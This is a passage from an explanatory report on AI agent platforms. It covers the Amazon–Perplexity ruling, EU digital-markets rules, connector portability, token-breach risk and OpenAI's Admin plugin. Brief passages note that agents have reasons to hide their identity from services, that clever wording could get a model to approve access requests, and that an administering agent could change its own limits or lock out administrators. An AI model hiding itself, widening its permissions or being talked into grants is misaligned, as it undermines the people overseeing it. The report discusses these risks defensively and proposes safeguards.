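The court also applied a rule that ambiguous criminal laws should be read in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading of the law could have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

The court didn't decide whether a user's consent could override Amazon's refusal. It had no need to, because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It limited the ruling to the facts before it, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

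The ruling may not protect agents that run in the cloud. Muse works from a virtual machine on Meta's servers, so Meta's computers do communicate with the shops it visits. The same is true of OpenAI's dots and ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. A court could still treat the user as the one who gains access, but Perplexity's case was fairly simple because Perplexity's own computers didn't communicate with the shop.

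In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

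A contract dispute could be worse for users, because they are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms and Amazon could close their accounts. Agents also have a reason to hide, since those that identify themselves are easier to block, and hidden agents are harder to oversee. A better rule would require agents to identify themselves and let services exclude them for stated security reasons, but not simply to protect a competing product.

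### What the Digital Markets Act covers

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control access to customers. The European Commission designates gatekeepers for particular services, which must belong to a fixed list of types, such as search engines and operating systems. According to the Commission, the act covered 23 services in 2025. The designated companies are Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

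Two of the duties would help users of agents. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free access to the device features that its own services use, which could let a rival assistant work as well on a phone as the built-in one. Gatekeepers must also let users continuously transfer their data to themselves or to a company they authorise. A bakery owner in Europe could therefore have her Amazon order history sent to the agent of her choice, but this right doesn't oblige Amazon to let the agent place an order.

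The Act currently has little power over OpenAI or Anthropic. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an AI service can't make a company a gatekeeper unless the service fits one of the types the Act lists. Size isn't the obstacle, since one of the Act's thresholds is 45 million monthly users in the EU and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

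*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers several service types in the EU's Digital Markets Act that might cover an AI agent, including search engines, browsers and virtual assistants. Virtual assistants seem the most natural fit, but the Commission had not designated any when it reviewed the Act in April 2026. The review left the list of service types unchanged and did not add generative AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. It did name AI as an enforcement priority, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so an agent could still come under the Act through an existing type.

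A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lets outsiders see some of what OpenAI does. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must assess risks, submit to independent audits and provide access to data. However, Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses. An audit of the search function might not examine how Work chooses a shop or uses a token. These duties also don't help users switch to another service.

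### What a connector standard can move

Open standards make it easier to switch between agent platforms. Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Without a shared standard, connecting ten services to four agent platforms can take up to 10 × 4 = 40 connectors. With a shared standard, each service builds one connector and each platform adds support once, for a total of 10 + 4 = 14 implementations.

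The bakery's owner can therefore probably use the same accounting program with another agent. But the standard doesn't require the accounting company to offer a connector, or the platform to list it. A service can also give one agent more functions than another. The standard describes how an agent and a tool communicate, so it doesn't transfer anything the old platform has stored.

Suppose a user moves to a new platform. Their mail, files and accounts stay where they are, because they belong to other services. The user has to sign in to each service again to issue new tokens and cancel the old ones. They also have to rebuild their schedules and approval rules by hand, and they lose the old action log unless they exported it.

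When a user switches agents, memory is the hardest part to move. European data protection law lets people obtain the data they provided to a company in a form that software can read, but this doesn't extend to what the company inferred about them. The user could copy saved preferences into the new agent, but patterns the old agent had worked out, such as which customers pay late, might not transfer. Even a complete copy could be risky, since it might include outdated orders or planted text.

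She can make leaving easier by keeping a list of the agent's standing tasks and permissions outside the platform. The register of agents described earlier would do this. She can also run one unimportant task on a second platform to find out what doesn't transfer before she has to move in a hurry.

### One place to control, one place to fail

A good argument for staying with one well-run platform is that it gives the administrator one place to remove a departing employee's access or set a rule such as "never send payroll data outside the firm". With five products, a former employee keeps access to any that somebody forgets.

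But a thief who breaks into the platform also needs to break in only once. Suppose the bakery could use five vendors, each with a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes its tokens, or one platform with better security and a 1% chance. If breaches are independent:

| | Five vendors | One platform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% | 1% |
| Average number of applications exposed per year | 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
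| Chance that all five are exposed in the same year | 0.02⁵ ≈ 3 in a billion | 1% |

The platform halves the average exposure but makes the worst outcome millions of times more likely. The figures are invented, and real breaches aren't independent, because vendors often share a cloud provider or a sign-in service. Still, the pattern holds whenever one company has all the tokens. Losing five tokens at once can be worse than losing each separately, because the thief can combine the access they give, as an attacker who misleads an integrated agent can.

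The 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft shows this at scale. Salesloft sold Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites and connected to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held the tokens for those connections. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

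From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. The victims included two security companies, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. They could have protected their own systems perfectly and still lost data, because the intruder used valid tokens that another company had failed to keep safe.

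On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which ended the intruder's access through them for every customer at once. Central control worked, but the intruder had already been exporting data for at least ten days. Drift was also a fairly narrow product. Most of the known theft involved Salesforce, although Google found that the intruder had also opened a very small number of mailboxes through Drift's email connection. An agent platform, by contrast, may hold tokens for a customer's mail, files, accounts and calendar together.

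A deployer can partly avoid both risks by setting policy in one place and keeping tokens in its own storage, so that a breach at the platform company exposes fewer tokens. Tokens that expire within an hour limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy, though this helps little if the thief can also steal the credential that renews them. Some services can tie a token to a cryptographic key, which makes a copied token useless without the key. The deployer should also be able to cancel access at each connected service, in case the platform is compromised or offline.

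### An agent that helps to administer agents

OpenAI has started to let the agent do part of the administrator's job. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026), published on 25 August, describes a plugin that can add and remove members, update groups, change which features and models a group may use, and adjust spending limits. It can also monitor requests for feature access, grant those that meet criteria set in advance, and send exceptions to a person.

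An agent that answers administrators' questions about permissions could improve oversight. An administrator who can ask "Who can use this feature, and why?" is more likely to find an old permission than one who has to search through several settings pages. But the agent also helps to change permissions, which are among the things that limit an agent.

OpenAI says that several checks remain:

- **The administrator's role.** The plugin works within the user's existing permissions. This is the firmest check, but it does little for the most senior administrators, who can change almost everything.
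- **A fixed set of actions.** The plugin turns each request into a supported action, so it can't invent a new kind of change. It can still choose the wrong person or group.
- **Policies and review.** The workspace's policies and approval requirements still apply, and administrators can review actions with broader impact first. OpenAI doesn't define "broader impact" in the announcement.
- **A result for each change.** Administrators can see what they requested, whether it succeeded and what changed. That helps them to correct a mistake after it takes effect.

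Automatic grants need the most care, because two rules that are each harmless alone can together give someone access that nobody decided to give. Suppose a firm lets the plugin grant a payroll feature to anyone in the finance group, and also lets it add people to groups when their managers ask. If a manager has a trainee added to the finance group so that he gets its mailing list, the trainee also gets the payroll feature.

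The reason an employee writes on a request is also text from someone other than the administrator. If a model judges whether the reason is good enough, an employee might get approval through clever wording. Such a session would have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it needs supervision. It is safer to use criteria that ordinary software can check, such as the employee's department in the personnel system, as long as the agent can't edit that record.

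OpenAI reports that a separate agent in Slack, together with other automated workflows, resolved about 45% of the company's own IT tickets. It gives no error rate for those workflows or for the Admin plugin, so the figure measures saved work, not whether the right people received access.

A cautious firm could use the plugin to find unused permissions and remove them, since a mistaken removal is usually easy to notice and reverse. It could require a second administrator, working outside the agent, to approve any change that creates an administrator, enables a connector or weakens logging. It also needs at least one administrator account that the agent can't alter, so a person can restore access if the agent locks everyone else out.
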